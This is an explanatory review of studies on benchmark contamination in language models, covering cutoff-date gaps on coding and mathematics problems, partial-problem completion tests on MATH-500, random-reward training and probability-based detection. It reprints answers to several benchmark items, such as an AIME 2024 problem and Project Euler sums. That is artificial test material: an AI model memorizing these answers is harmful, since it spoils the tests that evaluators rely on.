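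The models wrote a program for each Codeforces problem, and each program's score was the share of the problem's tests it passed. GPT-4's pass rate was 37% on problems from before the cutoff and 16% on later ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 27% to 13%.

These figures overstate the models' performance, because the researchers left out the longest tests, whose text Codeforces had cut short. For example, GPT-4 passed every remaining test on one of the newer problems, "Interesting Sections", which has a difficulty rating of 2,800 on a scale that goes up to 3,500. Its program tries every possible section in turn, which would presumably have been too slow for the longest inputs in the real contest.

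The answer to a Project Euler problem is usually a single number, and the researchers asked for only that number, without a program. This makes recall easier to recognise. One early problem is to find the sum of all multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000. A model can add the multiples of 3 (166,833) to those of 5 (99,500) and subtract the multiples of 15 (33,165), which were counted twice, to get 233,168. Another problem is to find the sum of all primes below two million, which is 142,913,828,922. There are 148,933 such primes, so a model that gives the sum at once, without running a program, has almost certainly recalled it. Neither GPT model solved any of the 70 or so Project Euler problems published after the cutoff.

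Roberts and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model did better on problems that people had copied more often. They searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for public projects that mentioned Codeforces or Project Euler, and counted how often each problem's title or number appeared in them. The count is only a rough stand-in for the number of copies in the training data, because titles such as "Garland" and "Cypher" are ordinary words that can match by accident, and a project can contain a solution without naming the problem.

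### Reading an odds ratio

The researchers then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how the pass rate depends on difficulty and GitHub mentions at the same time. In simplified form it is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × ln(difficulty) + *b*₂ × ln(GitHub mentions)

where *p* is the chance of passing a test. The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of passing. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 37% chance means odds of 0.37/0.63, or 0.59. The three *b* values can differ between problems from before the cutoff and problems from after it, so the regression can show whether GitHub mentions matter equally in both periods.

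An odds ratio is the number by which the odds multiply when one quantity increases by one unit and the other stays the same. For GitHub mentions, it equals *e* to the power of *b*₂. A ratio of 1 means no connection, and a ratio above 1 means the model does better on problems with more mentions. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, a one-unit increase means about 2.7 times as many mentions.

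| Model and website | Odds ratio before the cutoff (95% interval) | Odds ratio after the cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.044 (1.038 to 1.050) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 1.023 (1.017 to 1.030) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| Code Bison, Codeforces | 1.033 (1.027 to 1.040) | 1.023 (0.978 to 1.071) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.476 (1.127 to 1.947) | No problems solved |
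| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | 1.274 (0.954 to 1.714) | No problems solved |

A ratio of 1.044 is small. If GPT-4 has a 37% chance of passing a test, a 2.7-fold increase in mentions raises this to 38%, and a thousandfold increase raises it to 44%. On Project Euler, a tenfold increase in mentions multiplies GPT-4's odds by about 2.5. Mentions probably help more there because a model only has to remember one number, rather than a whole program as on Codeforces.

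### Why the GitHub link is better evidence than a drop

A drop in the pass rate alone has many possible causes, since newer problems might be harder, use less familiar ideas, or come with trickier tests. GitHub mentions allow a more specific comparison. For GPT-4 on Codeforces, the link between a problem's GitHub mentions and its pass rate vanished for problems released after September 2021, as one would expect if copies help only when they are in the training data. The link could also arise without recall, if people post more solutions to problems that are easy in some way the rating misses. But people went on posting solutions to new problems, so a link of that kind should have continued.

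The argument is well supported only for GPT-4 on Codeforces. GPT-3.5-Turbo's intervals before and after the cutoff overlap, so its ratio may not have changed. Code Bison had only 217 problems from after its cutoff, and the interval for those includes the earlier ratio. On Project Euler, neither GPT model solved any of the newer problems, so the link between GitHub mentions and success could not be measured for them.

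Even GPT-4's intervals are probably too narrow. The regression treats each test as a separate trial, but a program that passes one test of a problem is more likely to pass the others, so thousands of tests contain less information than thousands of independent trials would. GitHub mentions may also mean different things for old and recent problems. An old problem with many mentions may be a classic that teaches a standard technique, while a recent one may just have come from a contest with many participants. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an unmeasured cause of this kind.

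The GitHub ratio is also too small to account for the fall from 37% to 16%. Recall could still have been important if the training data contained at least one copy of nearly every old problem, because the first copy could have made much more difference than further copies. The regression cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that newer problems were harder for GPT-4.

Two further tests found little sign of memorization. In the first, the researchers gave a model the website's name and a problem's number and asked for the title. The number of GitHub mentions made no detectable difference to how much of the title the model got right, for problems from before or after the cutoff. In the second, they gave it the title and number and asked for the tags that Codeforces attaches to the problem, such as "graphs". More mentions did not improve these answers either, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo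 they were associated with slightly worse answers on the older problems (an odds ratio of 0.959). The researchers suggest that people copy the tags less often than the problem itself. That is reasonable, but the results still weaken the case for memorization a little, because a model that remembers a much-copied solution might be expected to remember the title too.

By the regression's estimates, doubling a problem's difficulty rating cut GPT-4's odds of passing a test by about 82% before the cutoff and 67% after it. Roberts and colleagues see the effect on newer problems as a sign that memorization did not fully determine what the model could do. GPT-4 could evidently solve some unfamiliar problems, mostly easy ones.

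### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a test containing 612 problems, each labelled with its contest date, from contests held between May 2023 and August 2024 on Codeforces and two similar websites, LeetCode and AtCoder. An evaluator can therefore compare models using only problems published after all of their cutoffs. When a developer had not published a cutoff, the researchers used the model's release date.

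Dating the problems was mainly a way to avoid contamination, but it also exposed probable cases of it. A 33-billion-parameter base model from DeepSeek solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month the model was released. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o also did noticeably worse on LeetCode problems published after about November 2023, its stated cutoff.

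On AtCoder, all the models' scores stayed fairly steady from month to month. GPT-4-Turbo and Mistral Large showed no significant change over time either. A cutoff gap can therefore appear on one website but not another. This may be because the training data contained more LeetCode solutions than AtCoder solutions, but LeetCode's problems may also have changed.

Jain and colleagues cite a parallel 2023 study of Codeforces by Yiming Huang and colleagues, which reported a "cliff like decline" in GPT-4's performance on problems from after September 2021, at every level of difficulty and for every type of problem. A shift toward harder problems, or toward types that GPT-4 was bad at, therefore can't fully explain the decline.

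New problems can also expose models that do well only on an old test. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60% on an expanded version of HumanEval, the set of exercises from 2021, ahead of a model about a hundred times larger. It scored 26% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems, well behind the larger model. Jain and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that training fitted the model to one test at the expense of similar ones. This comparison is weaker than one within a single website, because the two sets differ in style and difficulty as well as date.

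### Did the problems get harder?

Newer problems may be harder, which would also explain a drop in models' success after the cutoff. Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) found in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems* that models' success declined as problems became more recent, regardless of the difficulty human experts had assigned. They attribute this to the training data containing less material about newer problems. The expert ratings help rule out an obvious increase in difficulty, but they are only a rough guide to which problems are hard for a model.

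Ratings can also drift, because Codeforces calculates a problem's rating from how contestants did on it. If contestants get better over the years, a problem rated 1,600 today may be harder than one rated 1,600 in 2012. But this drift would be gradual, so it could hardly explain why GPT-4 stopped solving easy problems within a week or two of September 2021.

Roberts and colleagues checked whether difficulty had changed by sorting the Codeforces problems into four rating bands and comparing the mix before and after the cutoff. Their chi-squared test, a standard check of whether two mixes differ by more than chance, gave a value of 0.073, which they took as no sign of a difference. But they describe comparing normalized counts, or shares, and the test is only valid on raw counts. With four bands, chance alone produces an average value of about 3, so 0.073 is suspiciously low. If it was calculated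 from shares, the correct value for the 1,378 newer problems is about 100, which would be overwhelming evidence of a change. A value that large would result if two bands each shrank from 25% of the problems to about 18% and the other two each grew to about 32%.

The GitHub result does not depend on this check, because the regression already controls for rated difficulty. The fall from 37% to 16% is not adjusted for difficulty, so it could partly reflect a different mix of problems.

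The tests also changed. For problems from before the cutoff, the typical test input was about 20 characters long, both in the public tests that appear with the problem and in the private ones. For later problems, it was 38 characters in public tests and 27 in private ones. GPT-4 did better on the private tests of these newer problems than on the public ones, although contestants usually find private tests harder. Roberts and colleagues suspect that the shorter inputs made the private tests easier.

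A better way to separate difficulty from recall is to compare models with different cutoffs on the same problems. In an invented example, one model's cutoff is in August and another's is in December. The August model scores 50% on summer problems and 30% on autumn problems, while the December model scores 60% and 55%. The autumn problems were new only to the August model. If they were 5 points harder for both models, recall could explain the other 15 points of the August model's 20-point drop.

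LiveCodeBench makes a version of this comparison. The performance of DeepSeek's models dropped on LeetCode problems from September 2023, while GPT-4o's didn't drop until later in the autumn. If September's problems had simply been harder, GPT-4o should have done worse on them too. The comparison is imperfect, because a stronger model may cope better with harder problems, and a two-month period contains only about 40 LeetCode problems. But it is good evidence that the timing of a drop depends on the model as well as on the problems.

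### New questions from old papers

All of these studies used problems largely as people had published them. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the questions instead. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers that appeared on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into questions that had a single answer and required more than five steps of reasoning. A second model and then human checkers removed unsuitable questions, leaving 1,643.

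Eight models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025 answered the questions without web access. If training on the source papers had helped, the models should have done worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. Instead, their accuracy on those questions was 2.19 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78) across 16 comparisons, one for each model in each subject.

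The interval assumes that the 16 comparisons are independent, but they aren't, because all eight models answered the same questions. If the later questions happened to be easier, every model's score would rise. The average rise was also much larger in physics (about 3.6 points) than in mathematics (about 0.8). Two models' mathematics scores fell, o3-mini's by 3.5 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by 5.2. The results are fairly convincing evidence against a large, general drop, but weak evidence of a real improvement.

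One of the questions, from a June 2024 paper, shows why there may have been no drop. It concerns a sequence of numbers between −*K* and *K* that never changes direction. The task is to say how far along the sequence one might have to go to reach a stretch whose terms are all within *ε* of one another. The length of the stretch can depend on where it begins.

If *K* = 1, *ε* = 0.5 and each stretch is ten steps long, the sequence can change by at most 2 in total. The stretches run from term 0 to term 10, from term 10 to term 20, and so on. The sequence can change by 0.5 or more in at most four of them, because five such changes would add up to at least 2.5. It must therefore change by less than 0.5 in one of the first five stretches, which starts no later than term 40. The same argument works for any other values.

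A model could work this out without having seen the paper. It could also have learned the argument elsewhere, since the mathematician Terence Tao published a version of it on his blog in 2007. The paper's date is therefore a poor guide to when the answer became public. If the paper had appeared after the model's cutoff, the model could still recall the argument just as easily, and its score on the question would be no lower.

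### Blanks and rewordings

Zhang and colleagues then made a different kind of question from the same material by blanking out five terms in the abstract of each of 400 papers and asking three models to fill them in. The abstract of the paper in the previous example mentions "local stability for [blank] processes", where the missing word is presumably "stochastic". Filling in such a blank requires much less mathematics, and having seen the abstract would help.

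This time accuracy was lower after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama-4-Scout and 2.3 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. These drops are small, and with 2,000 blanks split about evenly between the two periods, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 2 points. On blanks from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, three other models had larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points. The evidence that accuracy on blanks falls after the cutoff therefore comes mostly from the earlier collection.

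To see whether the same thing happens in programming, Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems. It changed the story, names and test values but kept the solution method. For example, a task about matching round brackets might become one about square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on the original problems but not on the reworded ones.

A gap can close because a model gets worse at the old problems or because it gets better at the new ones. If rewording stops a model from recalling solutions, its accuracy should fall on the old problems and stay about the same on the new ones. If rewording makes the new problems clearer, the gap may close even if recall played no part. An evaluator therefore needs to look at both scores as well as the difference. Jo and colleagues found that a model often fails a coding problem once they have reworded it, which fits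 the recall explanation. Altered versions of competition problems test for the same effect more directly.

The researchers repeated the experiment with multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. Rewording the questions reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop after the cutoff from 7.6 points to 5.0 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 2.7 to 0.6. GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.0 to a rise of 2.8. These results are less useful for judging reasoning, because a model can't learn about an event it has never encountered by reasoning, so some drop is inevitable unless the answer options make the questions easy to guess. GPT-4's rise suggests that changes of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

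### Tracing an answer to a document

Accuracy scores cannot show whether a particular paper contributed to a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues investigated this with influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if one training document had counted slightly more during training. Retraining the model for each document would be far too expensive, so the calculation uses the finished model:

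influence of document *z* ≈ −∇*f* · (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a certain answer, and ∇*f* lists how *f* would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. *L*(*z*) is the model's prediction error on document *z*, and ∇*L*(*z*) lists how that error would respond to the same changes. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights to reduce the error. The matrix *G* describes how the slope of the error changes as the weights move, and dividing the slope by *G* estimates how far training would move the weights. The small constant *λ*, multiplied by the identity matrix *I*, keeps the division stable.

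Suppose a model has only two weights. Increasing the first by one unit would raise *f* by 3, and increasing the second by one unit would raise it by 1. If extra training on document A would move the weights by 0.2 and 0.1, its influence is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7, so it makes the answer more likely. If extra training on document B would move them by −0.1 and 0.3, its influence is 3 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0.3 = 0, so it doesn't affect this answer, even though it changes the model.

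A real model has billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate *G*. They also need the training documents, which most companies keep secret. Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. They chose 40 papers from those data and made two questions from each, one fill-in-the-blank and one written by o4-mini. For every question, they ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by influence.

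| Rank of the source paper among 10,000 documents | Fill-in-the-blank questions | Questions written by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| First | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| In the first three | 40 of 40 (100%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

Forty papers is a small sample, but the difference is much too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that OLMo 2 clearly recalled the papers when filling in the blanks, but the ranking alone doesn't establish this. A fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the paper's abstract, so the paper would probably rank highly whether or not the model answered correctly. High influence means the document made a particular output more likely, and that output need not be correct or copied from the document.

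The 10,000 documents are also a tiny part of the training data, so the most influential document for a question may have been a paper or textbook outside the sample. But a randomly chosen document would rank first for only one question in 10,000, so 7 out of 40 is far above chance. Some source papers clearly affected the answers to questions that o4-mini had written, though less often than they affected the blanks.

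### When there is no gap

Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can show no cutoff gap even if its training data is contaminated. All 40 papers were in OLMo 2's training data, yet most had no outstanding influence on the answers to o4-mini's questions. A test made up of such questions might show no gap even if the training data contained every source paper from before the cutoff.

Changes in difficulty over time can hide a gap between scores before and after the cutoff, as well as create one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that arXiv's rapid growth may have brought in more trivial papers and made the later questions easier. If having seen a paper raised a model's score by 3 percentage points, and the easier later questions raised it by 5, the score would be 2 points higher after the cutoff. That is close to the average the study found, even though contamination would have raised the model's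 score on the earlier questions.

Some models show no gap between old and new problems because they fail nearly all of them. Roberts and colleagues also tested OpenAI's older text-davinci-002, which passed under 1% on Codeforces, and Meta's Code Llama, which passed under 1% both before and after the cutoff. We can infer almost nothing from these scores about what was in the models' training data. A model that solves nearly every new problem also cannot do much better on old ones, however many solutions it has memorized.

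Problems from after the cutoff may not be entirely new to the model. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of material from after September 2021, and Roberts and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo's may have included more. A new contest problem can also be essentially the same as an older one. In both cases, the model scores higher on the supposedly unseen problems, which shrinks the gap between its scores on problems from before and after the cutoff.

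The main difficulty in testing a recent model is that few problems are newer than its cutoff. Every problem in these studies is older than the June 2026 cutoff of Anthropic's current models. LiveCodeBench collected about 20 problems a month from LeetCode, and at that rate July to November 2026 would supply about 100. If a model solves around half of these, chance alone could move its score by up to 10 points in either direction, so an evaluator using only LeetCode could easily miss a cutoff gap of 5 points.

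## MATH-500: asking a model to finish a problem it has only partly seen

Few problems are newer than a recent model's training cutoff, but an evaluator can test for recall with old problems by hiding part of each one. Nobody can solve a problem without knowing the whole question, but a model that has memorized the question can fill in the missing part.

Researchers have tried this partial-problem test mainly on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and probability. OpenAI researchers drew them in 2023 from MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems with worked solutions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. Most of the collection comes from American school competitions, whose problems and solutions had often been online for years by then.

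### Hiding the end of the question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave a model the first 60% of each problem as plain text, without the markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends. The model continued the text, always choosing the most probable next piece of text. The researchers counted how often the continuation matched the hidden part exactly (the completion rate) and how often it contained the correct final answer (the answer rate). They repeated the test with 40% and 80% of each problem.

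One problem asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because *n* must divide 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", it completed the question word for word and then answered 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B produced a different question, about divisors less than 50. Nothing in the prompt suggests 2²⁴, so Qwen had almost certainly been trained on a copy of the problem.

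The main results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, with 60% of each problem visible.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: completed | Answered | Llama3.1-8B: completed | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version (100 problems) | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

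The AIME is a yearly American school competition, and LiveMathBench is a test set released after Qwen2.5. Qwen completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems even when given only 40% of their text.

The answer rates are weaker evidence than they look. Under the same settings, Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given them in full, so its 2.4% on partial problems is not evidence for or against memorization. Qwen solved only 7% of the full LiveMathBench problems, so its low answer rate on the partial versions may just reflect their difficulty.

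The 2024 and 2025 AIME make a fairer comparison. Qwen solved four problems from 2024 and five from 2025 when it saw them in full, so the two years were about equally hard for it. With 60% of each problem visible, it completed six from 2024 and none from 2025. If the year made no difference, the chance that all six would come from 2024 would be about 1%.

### Remembering the question and remembering the answer

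A model that has recalled the rest of a question may still work out the answer by reasoning. The completion rate therefore shows that a model memorized problems, but not that it memorized their solutions. In some cases the model's response contains further evidence of memorization.

One AIME problem from 2024 asks how many triples of non-negative whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a* + *b* + *c* = 300 and *a*²*b* + *a*²*c* + *b*²*a* + *b*²*c* + *c*²*a* + *c*²*b* = 6,000,000

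The prompt gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the words before these equations but not the equations. The model supplied both, wrote a program to try the possibilities, and gave its output as 601, the correct answer. But the model could not run programs, and this one would have had to check about 45,000 triples.

The problem has a short solution. Together the equations imply (100 − *a*)(100 − *b*)(100 − *c*) = 0, so one of the numbers must be 100 and the other two must add up to 200. That gives 201 triples for each of the three positions the 100 can take. The triple (100, 100, 100) is counted three times, so the total is 3 × 201 − 2 = 601. Qwen's response did not use this argument. It almost certainly recalled 601 rather than getting it from the program it wrote.

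### Improvement from random rewards

These results mattered because researchers were using MATH-500 to study how models learn to reason. When post-training rewards verifiable answers, a program normally checks each of the model's solutions, and the training makes the correct ones more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave rewards at random instead, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones raised it by 29.1. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

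A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model had already learned. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Qwen might have memorized the test, and the training might have made those memories easier to retrieve. Or Qwen might be stronger at mathematics than Llama, so that almost any training would bring out its ability. If the second explanation is right, random rewards should also help on problems nobody has seen.

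To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length, and called the result RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in up to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The squares add up to 8,586. The inner division gives 5, and subtracting 35³ leaves −42,870. Dividing 94/6 by this gives about −0.000365, so the result is about 8,586.000365. The chance that this exact problem was in the training data is negligible.

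A model rarely gets every decimal right, so a simple reward for a correct answer would almost never be paid. The researchers gave partial credit instead:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the correct one. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to |*b*| to avoid dividing by zero.) In the example, an answer of 8,586 scores almost 1, and 8,587 scores about 0.5.

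They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for five-step and ten-step problems. With correct rewards, it improved steadily until its typical answer was better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. When they inverted the rewards, so that better answers earned less, performance collapsed.

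### How much the experiment settles

Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that their results rule out the explanation based on ability. Random rewards might bring out a skill that helps with competition problems but not with long arithmetic, which requires accuracy but little choice of method. The correct rewards also gave partial credit, unlike those in the original MATH-500 experiment. Still, the results make it harder to believe that random rewards improve Qwen's mathematics in general.

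Prompt format offers another explanation for much of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 in its official chat format but 72.2% when it received the problems as plain text, so a rise of about 21 points only brings it back to what it could already do. Spurious Rewards reports a gain of about 19 points without any training when meaningless placeholder text was used as the prompt. This explains why the score was so easy to raise, but it does not show whether the 72.2% came from memory or ability.

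Shao and colleagues themselves point to Qwen's habit of writing solutions as computer code without running it. Random-reward training increased how often Qwen did this from 65% to over 90%. Before training, its solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for those without. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to the training algorithm's cap on how far each update can raise the probability of a piece of text. If the cap is 20% above the current value, text with a probability of 50% can rise only to 60%. Text with a probability of 85% never reaches its cap, which would be 102%. The algorithm can therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to write, including a memorized answer.

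In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt that the cap is responsible, because Qwen often improved when they removed it. They argue that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, which produce fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded by chance. In support, they report that a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the training broke down. But they note that both the original Llama model and R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from the model's strength or from memorized answers.

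The best evidence that memory does not fully explain the gains from random rewards comes from newly generated problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained intermediate versions of OLMo 2 with random rewards and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. One version started at 13.5% and reached 80% in its best run, but the average gain was only 4.5 points over the 16 runs in that setting and 13.7 points in another. An earlier version of the model gained less from the same solutions and rewards. So random rewards can sometimes bring out a real ability, at least in a model whose earlier training has prepared it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, treats the cause of the effect as an open question, but the evidence that Qwen memorized MATH-500 problems does not depend on the answer.

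### When the ending can be guessed

A model may also complete a problem correctly because the rest is predictable. Suppose an evaluator uses this invented problem, written in the style of the AIME:

*A bag holds 4 red and 6 blue balls. Ana draws two balls without replacement. The probability that both are red is m/n, where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m+n.*

An evaluator who shows the first 80% of the problem's 34 words cuts it after "where *m* and *n*". The rest is a stock phrase that ends hundreds of competition problems, and a model that has read a few of them can supply it exactly. The visible part also contains everything needed to solve the problem. The probability is 4/10 × 3/9 = 2/15, so the answer is 17. A model that has never seen the problem could therefore pass both parts of the test.

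With 60% visible, the text stops at "The probability that both are". The model now has to guess whether the next word is "red" or "blue", and then the exact wording of the rest, so an exact match is much less likely. A model that guesses "red" would still get 17, but with "blue" the probability is 1/3 and the answer is 4.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this happens by running the test on seven models with 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, so any exact completion of them is a false alarm. The models exactly completed 6.2% of the 2026 problems when 80% of the text was visible, and none from either year when 40% or 60% was visible.

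Looser scoring with ROUGE-L caused false alarms even at 60%. ROUGE-L measures how much of the hidden text reappears in the same order, from 0 to 1. When Anand counted every score of at least 0.75 as a sign of memorization, he wrongly flagged 2.1% of the AIME results. On MATH-500, this rule flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most eight hidden words, but on only 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Cutting at 60% leaves eight or fewer hidden words in 36% of MATH-500 problems.

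Many of these endings are guessable because the beginning of the problem largely determines them, for example when the last words repeat a quantity already defined. Only a minority are stock phrases. Anand therefore compared each model with models from other families on the same problem, and kept a flag only if the others typically did badly. This cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate from 22.6% to 11.4%. Outside the Qwen2.5 family, no model's rate was above 1.6%.

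Guessing cannot explain the original result. Wu and colleagues counted exact matches with 60% of the text visible, and Anand found no false alarms in that setting. AIME problems may have less predictable endings than MATH-500 problems, but other models' results on MATH-500 give a rough idea of how often guessing succeeds. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% of the problems, and the models outside the Qwen2.5 family in Anand's study completed between 1.2% and 3.0%, compared with 54.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

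### When a contaminated model passes

A high completion rate is much better evidence that a model has seen the problems than a low rate is that it hasn't. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on R1's solutions. The original model completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems, but Anand found that the new one completed only 2.6%. The new model may still benefit from having seen the problems, even though it rarely completes them.

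Results for Alibaba's later Qwen3 models fit this pattern. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the base model Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 problems, while the post-trained Qwen3-8B completed 5.8%. Post-training cannot remove a problem from the data a model has already processed, but it evidently made this model much less likely to continue a text word for word. The same may be true of most commercial models, which have also been through post-training.

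The test can also miss problems that are known to be in the training data. Anand searched the public training data of OLMo 2 for a 15-word passage from the middle of each MATH-500 problem and found it for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to check. Yet Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found no sign of memorization when they gave OLMo 2 partial problems. Some of the 15-word matches may be accidental, but Anand also found 25-word passages from 77 of 219 longer problems, which is hard to explain by chance.

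The completion test can also miss semantic duplicates, because a model that learned from a reworded problem would not be expected to reproduce the original wording. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case by rewording MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math had trained on in their original form. With 40% of each problem visible, the model found the answer in at least one of 16 attempts for 38.6% of the originals but only 19.1% of the reworded versions.

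### Cutting off the written reasoning

Lan and colleagues propose a test, the Zero-CoT Probe, that still works on reworded problems. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The evaluator shows the model the whole problem but starts its reply with words such as "The final answer is", so the model has to answer at once. As with the radio puzzles, the model should still be able to give an answer it has memorized.

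Some models can do a good deal of mathematics without writing out any steps, so the test needs a control. The researchers had another model change the numbers and the story in each problem while keeping the method the same. One original problem asks for the average number of pages in 6 books that make a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the answer is 160. The control has 5 notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, which makes the answer 270, so having memorized 160 doesn't help.

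Alibaba's report confirms that Qwen2.5-Math was trained on problems from MATH's training set. On a sample of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct immediately gave the right answer for 53.1% of the originals, 47.1% of reworded versions with the same numbers, and 35.3% of the controls. On GSM1K, a set of school problems published after the model's training, the rates for originals and controls were almost equal, at 23.5% and 22.0%.

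The gap disappears when the model can reason before answering. It then solved 95.8% of the original problems from GSM8K, an older school mathematics set that was also in its training data, and 96.2% of the controls. Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that the two sets are equally difficult. But scores near 96% leave little room for a difference to show, and the controls might still be harder to answer without reasoning first, for example because their numbers are less convenient. The GSM1K result is more reassuring because changing the numbers in the same way produced no gap there.

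To summarise the evidence, the researchers convert the *p*-value of each gap into a "contamination confidence":

*B* = 1 / (−*e* × *p* × ln *p*) and confidence = *B* / (1 + *B*)

*B* is the most that a given *p*-value can favour contamination over no contamination. A *p*-value of 0.05 gives a *B* of about 2.5 and a confidence of 0.71. The formula assumes that contamination and no contamination were equally likely beforehand. For any *p*-value above about 0.37, the confidence is set at 0.5. The result is therefore an upper limit and cannot be evidence that a model is clean.

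On MATH-500 itself, the immediate answers of Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no sign of contamination. It got 34.0% of the originals and 32.4% of the controls right (confidence 0.52). The average probability that the model gave to the correct answer, a more sensitive measure, was 0.330 on the originals and 0.256 on the controls (confidence above 0.998). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the originals and 32.9% on the controls (confidence 0.98), while GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6% (confidence 0.55). The GPT-5.1 result is compatible with no contamination, but also with a small effect that right-or-wrong scoring missed.

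### Tests based on probability

A model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. If it has trained on a text, it will usually find that text less surprising. Researchers often measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability the model assigned to token *t* given the tokens before it. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its perplexity is about 1.4. A text the model predicts with certainty has a perplexity of 1.

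Low perplexity alone is weak evidence of contamination, because ordinary sentences are also easy to predict. One detection method compares each problem with reworded copies to check whether the original is unusually predictable. A test set counts as contaminated if more than 85% of its problems meet that criterion. Lan and colleagues tried the method on MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math had certainly trained on. Only 73% met the criterion, so the method failed to detect the contamination. For reworded versions of the problems, the share was only 19%.

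Short texts make the task harder. Suppose that training on a text raises the average ln *p* of its tokens by 0.3, and that ln *p* varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 2. The average over 400 tokens then has a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1, a third of the effect. Over 10 tokens the standard error is about 0.63, twice the effect. A typical MATH-500 problem has fewer than 30 words, and its answer may be a single number. Anand also cites several studies in which tests for whether a text was in the training data did little better than chance when the seen and unseen texts were of the same kind.

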